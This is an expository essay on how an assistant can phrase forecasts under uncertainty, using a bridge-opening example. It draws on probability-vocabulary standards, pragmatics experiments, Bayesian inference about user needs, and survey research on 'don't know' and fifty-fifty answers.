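An intelligence analyst and a climate scientist using the IPCC's scale would both call a 70% probability "likely". At 60%, the analyst would still say "likely", but the climate scientist would say "about as likely as not". The IPCC's categories also overlap, so a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely".

The shop owner breaks even on the lease when $10{,}000p = 30{,}000(1-p)$, or $p = 0.75$. In both vocabularies, "likely" covers probabilities above and below 0.75, so the owner couldn't use that word alone to decide about the lease. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution when there is enough information for one.

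Confidence is a separate judgment. IPCC authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to assign one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high, which should not be read as probabilities. American analysts base their confidence on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and their understanding of the topic.

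A little arithmetic shows why 0.7 needs this second label. Suppose the assistant treats its credence as a proportion of past cases. The ten comparable bridges, seven of them on time, give 0.7. Another assistant reaches 0.7 from one headline, which it treats as worth two bridges. Both then learn of another comparable bridge, which opened late. Their new credences are

$$\frac{0.7 \times 10}{11} \approx 0.64 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.7 \times 2}{3} \approx 0.47.$$

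On the American scale, the first assistant still says "likely", while the second has dropped to "roughly even chance". The two forecasts of 0.7 justify the same choice if the shop owner has to decide today. But if the decision can wait a week, an owner with the thinly supported forecast has more reason to wait, because new evidence could easily change it.

The two sets of rules treat a 0.7 based on thin evidence differently. IPCC authors should give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. If they had just one headline, they would describe the evidence as limited and leave the number out. They also shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. An American analyst would be expected to give the judgment anyway and state its weakness: "The bridge is likely to open by June. Our confidence is low, because we have only one news report."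 The directive bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in one sentence. "We have low confidence that it is likely to open" could easily be read as a prediction that it won't.

The American rule suits the shop owner, who has to make a decision and is better off with a weak forecast than none. For the reporter, the IPCC rule is a better fit because readers may remember the number and forget the caveat.

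### Building the sentence

The reporter's sentence, "The authority says it plans to open the bridge in June," used *attribution*. The reporter can easily show that the authority said this, but the sentence would be true whether the chance of a June opening was 95% or 20%. Readers also need to know how far to trust the authority, which may have reasons to claim it is on schedule. Under the American directive, analysts should describe a source's motivation, possible bias and expertise. A reporter could do something similar by saying how often the authority has met its dates.

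Another option is a condition, as in "If the inspection finds no faults, the bridge should open by June." This tells the reader what to watch for. It leaves out how likely the inspection is to go well. Say the chance of a clean inspection is 80%, the chance of a June opening after one is 87.5%, and the bridge can't open in June otherwise. The overall chance is then

$$0.8 \times 0.875 = 0.7,$$

but a reader who hears only about the 87.5% will be too optimistic. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider judging the cause and the effect separately for this reason. A condition can also be so loose that it protects the speaker from everything. "It will open in June if nothing goes wrong" can't fail if any delay counts as something going wrong.

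The speaker could widen the claim to "The bridge will probably open by the end of September", which has a credence of 0.9. This is less precise, so the shop owner loses the date on which the lease depends. It also adds no evidence, so an editor can still ask what supports the claim.

A base rate includes its evidence, as in "Seven of ten similar bridges at this stage went on to open on time." That stays true even if this bridge opens late. But it leaves out whatever makes this bridge different. Before the Gordie Howe bridge opened, other bridges' construction schedules would have been of very little help in judging the effect of a president's threat to block it. Someone also had to decide which ten bridges were similar, and a different ten might have given a different figure.

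These methods work better together. "The authority plans a June opening, and seven of ten similar bridges opened on time from this stage, so I'd put the chance at about 70 percent" lets the editor check the source, question the record and see how the number follows from them. The IPCC calls this sort of explanation a "traceable account". Such an account makes a considered forecast defensible too, because an August opening wouldn't show that the reasoning was bad.

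### The incentive to be vague

Judging claims by how defensible they are may reward people for protecting themselves, because the easiest claims to defend are often the least useful. An assistant that expects criticism after every wrong forecast could learn to say that the opening "remains subject to a number of factors". American intelligence officials evidently saw the same danger. The directive says analysts "should not avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong" and should address the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome.

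Psychologists have studied how people's judgment changes when they expect to justify it. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of this research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability improves judgment only under specific conditions. People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, while those who have already committed to a position tend to look for reasons why they were right. Extra effort can also make judgment worse, because people who expect to explain a judgment sometimes give more weight to irrelevant details.

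Accountability was most likely to produce self-critical thinking when, before forming an opinion, people learned that they would have to justify it. It also helped if they didn't know the audience's views, and if the audience was well informed, had a legitimate reason to ask, cared about accuracy, and cared more about how they reached the judgment than about the result. An editor who asks "What are you basing this on?" before the reporter has written anything meets several of these conditions. If a reader instead complains in August that the bridge is still closed, few of the conditions hold, and the reporter will probably defend the original story. The research covers many kinds of human judgment, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts and provides no direct evidence about language models.

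It suggests that the danger depends largely on when people have to justify themselves and what they have to justify. A vague answer is the safe choice if critics look only at whether the bridge opened in June, but it gives them nothing to approve of if they look at the evidence and reasoning.

A defensible claim about the future has to remain defensible even if events go against it, so there must be some outcome that would count against it. "The bridge may or may not open by June" fails this test because no outcome could count against it. "There is a 70 percent chance the bridge will open by June" passes, although one late opening would be only weak evidence against it. If a well-calibrated forecaster gave 70 percent to ten independent events, the chance that none of them would happen is $0.3^{10}$, or about six in a million, so a forecaster with that record would find it very hard to defend.

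A claim that could turn out false can still avoid the question. "The authority plans a June opening" would be false if the reporter had misread the announcement, but the editor can confirm every word of it without learning whether the bridge is likely to open in June.

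## How a question shows which answer is wanted

A reporter and a shop owner might both type only "Will the bridge open by June?", but "The authority plans a June opening" is a good answer for the reporter and a poor one for the shop owner. People deal with this sort of problem constantly. When a stranger asks "Do you have the time?", hardly anyone just answers "Yes". *Pragmatics*, the study of how people get from a speaker's words to what the speaker means, has several accounts of how they do it.

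### Enough information and enough evidence

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate by following certain maxims. Under two of these, speakers should not say what they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (the maxim of quality), and they should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more (the maxim of quantity).

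The maxims of quantity and quality can conflict. In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday in France wants to visit a friend and asks where the friend lives. The reply, "Somewhere in the South of France," is too vague to plan a visit around, so it gives less information than the maxim of quantity requires. The listener can infer that the speaker doesn't know the town and that naming one would have broken the maxim of quality.

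An assistant has the same conflict when it chooses between "by June 15" and the safer "by the end of September". The maxims don't settle which to say, because how much information is "required" and how much evidence is "adequate" both depend on what the exchange is for.

Linguists often describe the purpose of a conversation as a *question under discussion*, which the people talking are trying to answer together. It may be broader than the question somebody has just asked. For the shop owner, it is probably "Should I sign the lease now?", and the opening date is only part of it.

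Agha and Warstadt (2020) point out that this idea is too strict if it requires a relevant reply to rule out at least one possible answer. If someone asks "Should we cancel the picnic?", the reply "If it rains" is plainly relevant, but it rules out neither yes nor no. The strict version would also exclude "about 70 percent" as a reply about the bridge. An account that covers forecasts has to treat replies as relevant even if they only shift the odds.

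The linguist Robert van Rooy ties the meaning of a question to a decision that the asker faces. In *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, he uses this to explain why some questions call for a complete list and others for a single example. A tourist who asks where to buy coffee needs one café, while an inspector who asks the same question may need all of them.

On this view, an answer's value depends on what the asker would otherwise have done. Suppose the shop owner believes there is an 80% chance of a June opening and is about to sign. The assistant explains why it thinks the chance is 70%, and the owner accepts that. Signing at 70% would lose $2,000 on average compared with waiting, so the answer saves the owner that much. If the assistant had said 90%, the owner would have signed anyway, so the answer would have been worth nothing for this decision.

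The account fits the shop owner best. The reporter has a decision too, about what to print, but the payoffs have to include whether an editor will accept the sentence. The friend making conversation doesn't seem to be deciding anything.

### Asking strangers the time

*Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time* (Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, 2002) describes the best-known experiments on how people infer the precision someone needs. Experimenters in France approached people in public places and asked the time. A person whose watch shows 3:08 can say "3:08" or round it to "3:10".

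The experimenters didn't look at the watches. They relied on the fact that a fifth of all times, expressed to the minute, end in a multiple of five anyway. If a share $m$ of the answers are multiples of five, the share of people who round is

$$\frac{m - 0.2}{0.8}.$$

So if 65.8% of answers are multiples of five, about 57% of people are rounders.

| Place | Group | Rounders |
|---|---|---|
| University entrance, Paris | Analogue watch | 97% |
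| | Digital watch | 57% |
| Shopping centre, Lille | Plain request for the time | 94% |
| | Asker says "My watch is going wrong" | 49% |
| Luxembourg Gardens, Paris | Asker's appointment is 16 to 30 minutes away | 97% |
| | Asker's appointment is 14 minutes away or less | 75% |

Each group had between 38 and 59 usable answers. The first comparison tests whether people round out of laziness. Reading "3:08" off a digital display takes less effort than rounding it, but most people with digital watches still rounded.

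The second experiment tests whether people round the time because they don't trust their watches. Everyone asked in Lille wore an analogue watch, and the only difference was that some of them saw the experimenter holding a watch that needed setting. This roughly halved the share who rounded, so even an explicit cue only partly worked. Those who still rounded may have been lazy or cautious.

The Luxembourg Gardens result is the most relevant to an assistant because the experimenter never said that the exact minute mattered, only "I have an appointment at" a given time. Some people evidently worked out that two minutes matter more when the appointment is close. But the effect was smaller than in Lille, which suggests that people miss many implicit cues.

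Van der Henst and colleagues think these results count against Grice, because someone who says "3:10" at 3:08 has said something false, strictly speaking, to give the listener a number that is easier to use. Wilson and Sperber (2002) argue more generally, in *Truthfulness and Relevance*, that listeners expect what they hear to be relevant rather than literally true. A defender of Grice could reply that "3:10" in the street means "about 3:10", which is true. The experiments don't show which description is right.

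Both sides can accept the condition Van der Henst and colleagues put on rounding, that the conclusions the listener is entitled to draw must be true. In a forecast, rounding a credence of 0.68 to "about 70 percent" is harmless for nearly everyone, but turning 0.7 into "yes, it will" is not harmless for the shop owner, who breaks even at 0.75. Even rounding 0.73 up to "about three in four" would hide from the owner that the odds favour waiting, much as "3:30" would mislead somebody at 3:28 who has a 3:30 appointment.

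In *Striving for optimal relevance when answering questions*, Gibbs and Bryant (2008) report four more experiments on real answers to questions about the time. They also studied the pauses, "uh"s and "um"s in the answers, and argue that these help listeners see, for example, that a rounded answer is good enough. A typed reply has no pauses, so an assistant has to put that information into words.

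### A police officer and a neighbour

All of those people could see the right answer on their watches, but some participants in Mühlenbernd and Solt's *Modeling (im)precision in context* (2022) could not. The study's 499 participants were asked to imagine that they had witnessed a car accident and looked at their watch. In the scenario, either a police officer taking a statement or a neighbour at a party then asked what time it had happened. Most participants saw a clock showing an exact time, such as 8:28. The rest saw only that the accident took place between 8:26 and 8:34.

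People who knew the exact minute rounded the time more often for the neighbour than for the police officer. People who knew only the range tended to give the police officer an interval, such as "between 8:26 and 8:34", and the neighbour a plain "8:30". This second difference fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.077$), so it needs to be replicated.

If this result holds up, a formal setting alone isn't a reason to be more precise. People who knew the minute gave the police officer a finer answer, and people who didn't gave a coarser one. The model has separate weights for accuracy and for round numbers, and its accuracy term shows why the second group would widen their answers. With nine possible minutes, "8:32" has one chance in nine of being true, while "about 8:30" has seven if it covers 8:27 to 8:33.

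Like the witness who saw only a range, an assistant nearly always lacks the evidence for an exact answer. When a user mentions a report, "June 12" is therefore the wrong way to sound careful. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) note that people are more likely to rely on a fine-grained expression, and that a precise number is cooperative only when the precision is warranted and useful. "A 71.4 percent chance" would suggest better evidence than ten comparable bridges can provide.

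### Answering more than the question

People infer how precise an answer should be, and also what else the asker would want to know. In *Overinformative Question Answering by Humans and Machines*, Tsvilodub, Franke and colleagues (2023) gave 162 people scenes to respond to. In one, the participant is tending a bar that has only iced coffee, soda and Chardonnay, and a customer asks, "Do you have iced tea?" "No" is a complete answer, but participants could type whatever they liked.

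About half of the answers (52%) offered only the best substitute, here the iced coffee. Another 20% said only "no", 18% mentioned a similar but less suitable option such as the soda, and 10% listed everything. Almost nobody offered only the Chardonnay.

People might be picking whatever most resembles the thing requested, without considering the customer's purpose. A second experiment, with 130 people, tested this by keeping the question fixed and changing the reason for it. Tsvilodub, Franke and Hawkins, in *Modeling Decision Problems for Relevant Answers to Polar Questions*, give an example in which someone asks you for a blanket and you have only a sleeping bag, bubble wrap, a pillow and a carpet. The sleeping bag is the best substitute if the asker is having friends to sleep over, but the bubble wrap is better if they have a large mirror to move. Participants' suggestions changed with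 the purpose.

In *Integrating Neural and Symbolic Components in a Model of Pragmatic Question-Answering*, Tsvilodub, Hawkins and Franke (2025) asked another 50 people to explain why such an answer was reasonable. 43% of the explanations referred to what the asker wanted, another 20% to features that mattered for that goal, and 21% to general similarity. The researchers call this "mild prima facie support" for their theory.

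The theory, which Hawkins, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2025), in *Relevant answers to polar questions*, also develop, is van Rooy's idea with an inference added. The answerer assumes that people choose questions that will help with their decision, and reasons backwards from the question $q$ to the decision $D$:

$$P(D \mid q) \propto P(q \mid D)\,P(D).$$

Someone who wanted iced coffee would have asked for it, so someone who asks for iced tea probably wants iced tea. The answerer then picks the reply that would help that person most, after subtracting a penalty for each extra item mentioned. According to the notes on the paper in Linglib, an online library of linguistic theories, the model predicts that 62% of replies will offer only the best substitute and 22% will be a bare "no", which is fairly close to what people did.

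The model in those notes has a setting for how much answerers care about the asker's decision as opposed to being informative in general. The best-fitting value was 0.96 for the bar scenes but 0.29 for the scenes with two purposes. Because these values differ so much between two similar tasks, the theory can't yet predict how much weight people will give to a decision in a new task.

Language models have had more trouble with this. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3 listed every available option in 42% of its replies to the two-purpose scenes, compared with 3% for people. Giving it one worked example that ended in a good answer reduced this to zero, while explaining the reasoning without the answer only reduced it to 39%. GPT-3 is now several generations old, so these results don't show what current models do.

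The 2025 experiments used GPT-4o-mini, also an old model by now, as a component of the theory. Its ratings of how useful each substitute would be correlated strongly with people's ratings (0.92). The combination generally matched human answers better when the researchers split the task into steps, such as inferring the asker's goal and then choosing a reply, than when they described all the reasoning in one prompt. But the goals the model proposed were mostly about the requested item, while people proposed a wider range, often including social goals. A model with this limitation could easily overlook the editor who will read the reporter's sentence.

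These are factual questions about what is in stock, so they provide no direct evidence about forecasts. But a shop owner who asks about June and hears "70 percent, and 90 percent by the end of September" has received the equivalent of the iced coffee.

### Reading the cues

The most obvious cue is the wording of the question, which is also easy to take too literally.

| The user writes | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
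|---|---|---|
| "What's your gut feeling?" | A best guess | People also say this before acting on the answer |
| "Do you think it'll open by June?" | A best guess or a considered forecast | "Do you think" may just be politeness |
| "What are the odds?" | A considered forecast | It can be a casual phrase from someone who doesn't want a number |
| "Is it established that it'll open by June?" | A defensible claim | A truthful "no" may sound like "it probably won't" |
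| "Just tell me yes or no" | A short answer | The user may want brevity and not certainty |

A user who asks "Is it established?" is asking about the state of the evidence. The answer could be "no" even when the assistant is 90% confident that the claim is true, so the reply should usually include that confidence too. A user who says "Just tell me yes or no" is most often tired of long replies. "Probably yes" is short and keeps the uncertainty, while "yes" alone would make 70% confidence sound like certainty.

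The answer format is a cue, but the user may not have chosen it. A box that accepts a number from 0 to 100 calls for a considered forecast, and a spreadsheet cell labeled "opening date" calls for a best guess. But the person who designed the spreadsheet may not have been interested in forecasting, and colleagues who read it later may treat the date as a promise.

High stakes suggest that the user needs a considered forecast, because the right choice may depend on whether the chance is 70% or 80%. But users don't always mention what is at stake, and some exaggerate it to get a fuller reply. Others have already made the decision and want to hear that it was sensible. An assistant can also mistake urgency for importance, since someone who writes "I NEED to know!!" may have only a five-dollar bet at stake.

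A user who plans to share the answer with other people probably wants a defensible claim, since they may have to answer questions about it later. But sometimes those people want a forecast. For example, a city's transport planners might need a probability to put in a report, and a sentence about the authority's plans would be of little use to them.

An assistant can infer something about its users from the deployment setting, meaning the product it runs in and the developer's instructions, before they type anything. People who use a newsroom's research tool are more likely than most to want something they can print, though a journalist may also use it to ask about their drive home. The setting gives little help when the assistant is a general-purpose one.

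### Updating on a cue

Cues like these make some kinds of answer more likely to be the one wanted, but they don't show for certain which one is, so Bayes' theorem is a natural way to combine them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that among people who ask whether a bridge will open by June, 60% want a best guess, 30% want a considered forecast and 10% want a defensible claim. One of them adds, "I'm putting this in a report." Suppose also that 2% of those who want a best guess would add this, compared with 20% of those who want a forecast and 60% of those who want a defensible claim.

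Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of seeing the cue, and then dividing by the total, gives the new probabilities:

| Register | Before | Chance of the cue | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| Considered forecast | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.060 | 0.45 |
| Defensible claim | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 0.45 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.132 | 1 |

The cue makes it very unlikely that the user wants a best guess, and it leaves the other two answers equally likely. People who want a defensible claim use the cue three times as often as people who want the remaining answer, but they were rarer to begin with. In a newsroom tool with starting probabilities of 0.1 for the best guess, 0.3 for the remaining answer and 0.6 for the defensible claim, the same cue would raise the probability of the defensible claim to about 0.85.

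A user who doesn't mention a report is less likely to want a defensible claim. On these numbers, though, the probability falls only from 0.1 to about 0.05, because many people who will quote an answer never say so.

An assistant can easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose the user goes on to write, "My manager will read it." Most reports have a reader, often a manager, so the assistant learns little from this sentence that it hadn't already learned from the first. If it treated the sentence as a fresh cue with the same likelihoods, it would raise the probability that the user wants a defensible claim to about 0.75.

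The 0.45 is about the user, so it doesn't change the 0.7 for the bridge. A message can change both numbers if it also contains news about the bridge. If the user writes, "I'm putting this in a report, and an inspector told me this morning that there's a crack in the deck," the assistant should lower the 0.7 if it believes the part about the crack.

When a best guess and a defensible claim fit a question equally well, the assistant's choice between them depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

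### Learning during a conversation

Earlier turns are often the best cue, because they show how this user talks. In *I know what you're probably going to say* (2020), Schuster and Degen studied how listeners adapt to a speaker's words for uncertainty. Participants saw speakers describe the chance of getting a gumball of a certain colour from a machine with its contents in view. When the chance was 60%, a confident speaker said "You'll probably get" that colour, while a cautious speaker said "You might".

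After a short exposure, participants expected the two speakers to use the words differently. They also took the same word to indicate a higher chance when it came from the cautious speaker. The odds were visible, so this is evidence about how people interpret words, not how they forecast.

An assistant can learn what a user means by words like "probably". If a user said that a colleague would "probably" turn up and later described that as "basically a coin toss", the assistant has reason to read that user's "probably" as expressing little confidence and to reply with a number. The user can also learn what the assistant means by "probably", provided the assistant uses it consistently, for example always for a probability of 0.7 rather than for anything between 0.55 and 0.95.

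The user's reactions also help show which kind of answer they want. If the assistant says "about 70 percent" and the user writes back "based on what?", the user probably wants to see the evidence. "So is that a yes?" is less clear, because the user may have wanted a best guess all along or may want a firmer commitment than the assistant can honestly give.

Earlier messages can be misleading when the user's purpose changes. Someone may chat about the bridge for ten messages and then write, "OK, so should I sign the lease on Friday?" An assistant that has been making casual guesses should stop at that point, because the question about the lease is better evidence of what the user needs now than the small talk before it.

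### Where the inference fails

Sometimes a user has more than one motive. In an example from *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance*, you are thinking of asking a new colleague, Joe, on a date. You've heard that he has two children, so you ask a coworker whether he is married. You want the truth, but you also hope the answer is no. The paper suggests that people in this position might find an unwelcome answer less relevant than it is, although its experiment found no evidence that participants systematically did so.

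A shop owner who has already picked out the paint may be hoping for a yes. If an assistant notices this, it has a reason to word the answer kindly, but not to raise the odds it gives. If the owner also writes the local traders' newsletter, the same question calls for both a best guess and a defensible claim.

Cultural differences are harder to assess because none of these experiments compared cultures. Van der Henst and colleagues approached people in France, and the first experiment used only male science students. The participants in the bar and blanket experiments were native English speakers in the United States and Britain. Conventions about rounding, bluntness and saying "I don't know" could well differ elsewhere. A user writing in a second language may also seem to demand certainty only because they don't know the phrases that would soften the question.

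The hardest case is a user who doesn't know what they need. Inferring a decision from a question assumes that people ask questions that suit their purposes. A shop owner who has never worked out that the lease breaks even at 75% may sincerely ask for "just your gut feeling", and everything in the wording will suggest a best guess. The assistant could correctly infer what the owner wants and still give an answer that could cost them money. It could recognise the need only if the owner mentioned the lease, which they may not think to do.

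## What survey research found about asking people to guess

Survey designers can word a question to invite a guess, discourage one or offer a "don't know" option. To measure the effect of the wording, they usually run a *split-ballot experiment*, in which they randomly divide a sample, give each part a different wording and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large enough groups can be attributed to the wording.

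### Offering a way out

In 1981, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser published some of the best-known experiments on offering survey respondents a "no opinion" option. Some respondents heard a question that didn't mention the option, so anyone without a view had to volunteer that. Others heard that they could say they had no opinion. The offer led about 22% more respondents to say so. In eleven sets of experiments by various researchers, published between 1964 and 1991, the increase ranged from 9% to 24% and averaged 16%. Hippler (1988), in *No opinion filters*, counts research on such offers among the most reliable work on question wording.

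*The causes of no opinion responses to attitude measures in surveys* (2002) discusses Schuman and Presser's explanation that respondents "play by the rules of the game". They pick from the answers on offer, and a question that offers only "agree" and "disagree" implies that they ought to have a view. So neither a question with a no-opinion option nor one without it gives a true count of the people who have no opinion. "Have you thought much about this issue?" sets a higher bar for having an opinion than "or don't you have an opinion on this?", so it leads to more people being counted as having none.

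Survey respondents may invent a view if they aren't offered a "no opinion" option, because the question seems to require one, but offering it may lead people who do have a view to choose it because it is easier. Researchers disagree about which mistake is worse. Jon Krosnick and colleagues analysed surveys from around 1990 and concluded that offering the option discourages people from working out what they think and shrinks the sample without improving the data.

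An assistant is in the respondent's position here. A user who adds "it's fine to say you don't know" changes which answers are acceptable, but the assistant's confidence in its guess is still 0.7. It is harder to tell from opinion questions whether people who say "don't know" are holding anything back, because those questions have no right answers, so researchers have used political quizzes to find out.

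### What "don't know" hides

Suppose bold people and cautious people answer a true-or-false question, and half of each group knows the answer. The rest of the bold group guesses, and half of those guesses are right, so the group scores 75%. The rest of the cautious group says "don't know", so that group scores 50%, although both groups know the same amount.

Jeffery Mondak, a political scientist, argued in a series of articles, some with colleagues such as Belinda Davis, that ordinary measures of political knowledge are flawed. In *Reconsidering the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, he objected to treating wrong answers and "don't know" as the same absence of knowledge. Mondak and Davis also argued that "don't know" can conceal partial knowledge, as when somebody leans towards the right answer but isn't sure enough to give it. Borrowing from educational testing, they proposed leaving out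 the "don't know" option and getting everyone to answer.

Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2007), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, directly tested whether people who answer "don't know" have partial knowledge. They asked people who had chosen "don't know" for a "best guess". Anyone with partial knowledge should beat chance, which is 50% on a true-or-false question and a third on a question with three equally plausible options. As a group, these people did statistically no better than chance.

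In 2011, Robert Luskin and John Bullock randomly varied how much a survey encouraged or discouraged answering "don't know". If people were hiding knowledge, discouraging that answer should produce more right answers than luck would. On multiple-choice questions, right answers rose a lot, but mostly through lucky guesses. On open-ended questions, where luck helps much less, there was a real but small gain.

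These results leave room for a little hidden knowledge. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, an appendix to a statistical model of quiz answers, cites research suggesting that about 3% of people who know an answer still mark "don't know". Say that 600 people in 1,000 know the answer to a true-or-false question and 18 of them (3%) say "don't know", along with all 400 who don't know it. If all 418 then guess, the expected number of right answers is

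$$18 + \frac{400}{2} = 218,$$

or 52.2%. Researchers would need around 2,000 "don't know" answers before a gap that small counted as statistically significant. "No better than chance" therefore rules out a large store of hidden knowledge, which is what Mondak and Davis needed for their claim that the public knows much more than surveys show.

Their complaint about fairness survives, and the experiments arguably strengthen it. If people who say "don't know" really have nothing to go on, the extra points that bold people earn by guessing are pure luck. Making everyone guess would put both groups at 75%, which is fair but too high. A researcher can try to remove the luck afterwards. If a share $K$ of people know the answer and the rest guess at random among $n$ options, the share of right answers is

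$$R = K + \frac{1-K}{n}, \quad\text{so}\quad K = \frac{nR - 1}{n - 1}.$$

With $R = 0.75$ and $n = 2$, this recovers the true 50%. But the correction is accurate only if people guess at random, and they don't when one wrong option looks silly and another looks tempting. *Response Options and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2021) found, in a preregistered experiment on a national sample, that the number and difficulty of the options matter more than whether a question offers options at all.

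*Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option* (2021) repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment online. Their result held on two survey platforms but not on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Workers there did answer "don't know" when they had relevant knowledge. The paper attributes this to the many attention checks and other quality controls they had met, which had taught them to avoid errors. If so, "don't know" partly reflects what people expect to happen if they are wrong. A language model trained with penalties for wrong answers could behave like those workers, though an experiment on people can't establish that.

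"Don't know" is also a crude measure. *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"* (2021) found that, across 161 questions from 11 surveys, the share of people saying "don't know" explained about half of the variation in how confident everybody else was. This suggests that people who say "don't know" are at the bottom of the same scale of confidence as people who give answers. An obvious improvement is to ask everybody for an answer and how certain they are of it. YouGov's *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* tested this kind of format and reports that it measures men's and women's knowledge similarly and makes people less likely to look up the answers.

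All of this evidence concerns facts. An assistant may say "I don't know" because it has no evidence about the bridge, or it may say so despite putting the probability of "yes" at 0.7, and the user can't tell which. If pressed for a guess, it may say "yes" in either case, but without evidence that guess is no more reliable than a coin toss.

### When 50 doesn't mean 50

Survey researchers often ask people for the probability of a future event, which lets those who are unsure pick a number in the middle. Many of them pick exactly 50, even for fairly unlikely events such as dying of breast cancer, so a chart of the answers has a spike there.

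Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the spike in answers of 50% to people who use "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense, to mean they have no idea. The spike appeared when people had to supply their own number and disappeared when they chose from a scale with the possible answers marked on it. So the same belief can lead to different numbers depending on the response format.

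The effect on an average can be large. If 80% of people think an event has a 5% chance and the other 20% write "50" because they have no idea, the average answer is

$$0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 50 = 14,$$

nearly three times what anybody with a view believes. A newspaper might report that the public greatly exaggerates the risk.

Deleting every 50 is a poor way to clean survey data, because some 50s are genuine forecasts and some people who have no idea give other numbers. *What can we learn from the fifties?* looked at people's expectations about share returns between 1999 and 2001 and estimated that at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. But 50s made up at most 70% of the answers it identified as uninformative, so deleting them would leave at least 30% of those answers in the data.

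It may be simpler to ask people what they meant. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to indicate whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. The second answer shows whether people thought they had grounds for their number, which the number alone doesn't show.

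Users can misread an assistant's "about 50 percent" in the same way unless the assistant explains what the estimate is based on. An assistant can also misread a user who writes "I figured it was 50–50", which may be an estimate or may only mean "I don't know". If the assistant treats an "I don't know" as evidence, it will move its own forecast towards 50 percent for no reason.

Replacing the number with words doesn't help. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, in numbers or in both, and compared their interpretations with an official scale of the kind intelligence analysts use. People who saw only words were worse at telling low probabilities from high ones and more prone to the spike at 50. People who saw both words and numbers did no better than those who saw only numbers. The experiment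 tested how people read probabilities rather than how they forecast, but it suggests that adding "likely" to "about 70 percent" doesn't help.

The same gap appeared among experts making a real forecast in 2005. As bird flu spread, the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant called a meeting of public health and technology experts. Before the meeting, researchers asked them for the probability that H5N1 would begin to pass efficiently between humans within three years. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, most of the public health experts put it at around 10%, while the technology experts gave higher figures. The essay suggests that the technology experts had noticed how worried the specialists were and inferred a high probability. But even a 10% chance of a deadly pandemic would justify that worry. Without a number, a listener can easily mistake concern about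 how bad an outcome would be for a belief that it is likely.

### One number from a whole distribution

Users often want a single figure. Someone who asks "When will it open?" is asking for a date and might be annoyed by a table of probabilities. But a forecaster with a distribution in mind can reduce it to a single figure in several ways, and the results can differ widely.

Take the assistant's credences for the opening date: 0.45 by June 15, 0.25 in the second half of June, 0.2 between July and September, and 0.1 later. The likeliest of these periods is the one ending on June 15. The median, the date by which the bridge is as likely as not to have opened, is around June 18. For the mean, assume that openings in the four periods would fall on average on June 8, June 23, August 15 and December 28, which are 7, 22, 75 and 210 days after June 1. The mean delay after June 1 is then

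$$0.45 \times 7 + 0.25 \times 22 + 0.2 \times 75 + 0.1 \times 210 \approx 45 \text{ days},$$

or mid-July. "Early June", "June 18" and "mid-July" are all honest summaries of the same beliefs. The mean is so late because a small chance of a very long delay pulls it along. (Which summary earns the best score depends on the scoring rule.)

Participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey, predict a single figure for economic growth and another for inflation. They also divide 100% probability among ranges of possible outcomes for each. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, checked each forecaster's predictions against that forecaster's own distributions. Most predictions were close to the centre of the distribution, but those that weren't tended to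 give a more favourable picture of the economy than the forecaster's probabilities did.

The choice of summary can't easily explain this tilt, because Engelberg and colleagues found a tilt towards good news whether they compared the predictions with the mean, the median or the mode. The forecasters may have been hopeful, or they may have updated the headline number more often than the ranges behind it. Either way, someone who sees only "2.5 percent growth" can't tell that the forecaster thinks growth below 2.5 percent is more likely than growth above it.

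This is some of the most direct evidence on how a best guess differs from a considered forecast, because the same people gave both about the future at the same time. For most of them, the two agreed. An assistant that gives a single date could still check it against its own probabilities, and this check matters most when one outcome would please the user.

Asking for a full distribution also helps when combining several people's forecasts. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) used judgments from 530 experts about 580 quantities from their own fields, chosen so that researchers could check the answers. Combining the experts' full distributions and then taking the median gave better predictions than combining their separate medians. This makes sense because an expert who is very unsure spreads the probability widely,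 which has less effect on the combined median. If each expert gives only one number, a wild guess counts as much as a careful estimate. Many of the quantities were existing facts that the experts couldn't look up, so the result applies to forecasts only by extension.

### Letting interviewers explain the question

People can also answer wrongly because they understood the question differently from its author. Many survey organisations forbid interviewers to help. If a respondent asks what "household furniture" includes, a strict interviewer repeats the question or says "whatever it means to you". The rule is meant to stop interviewers from steering answers, and ensures everyone hears the same words.

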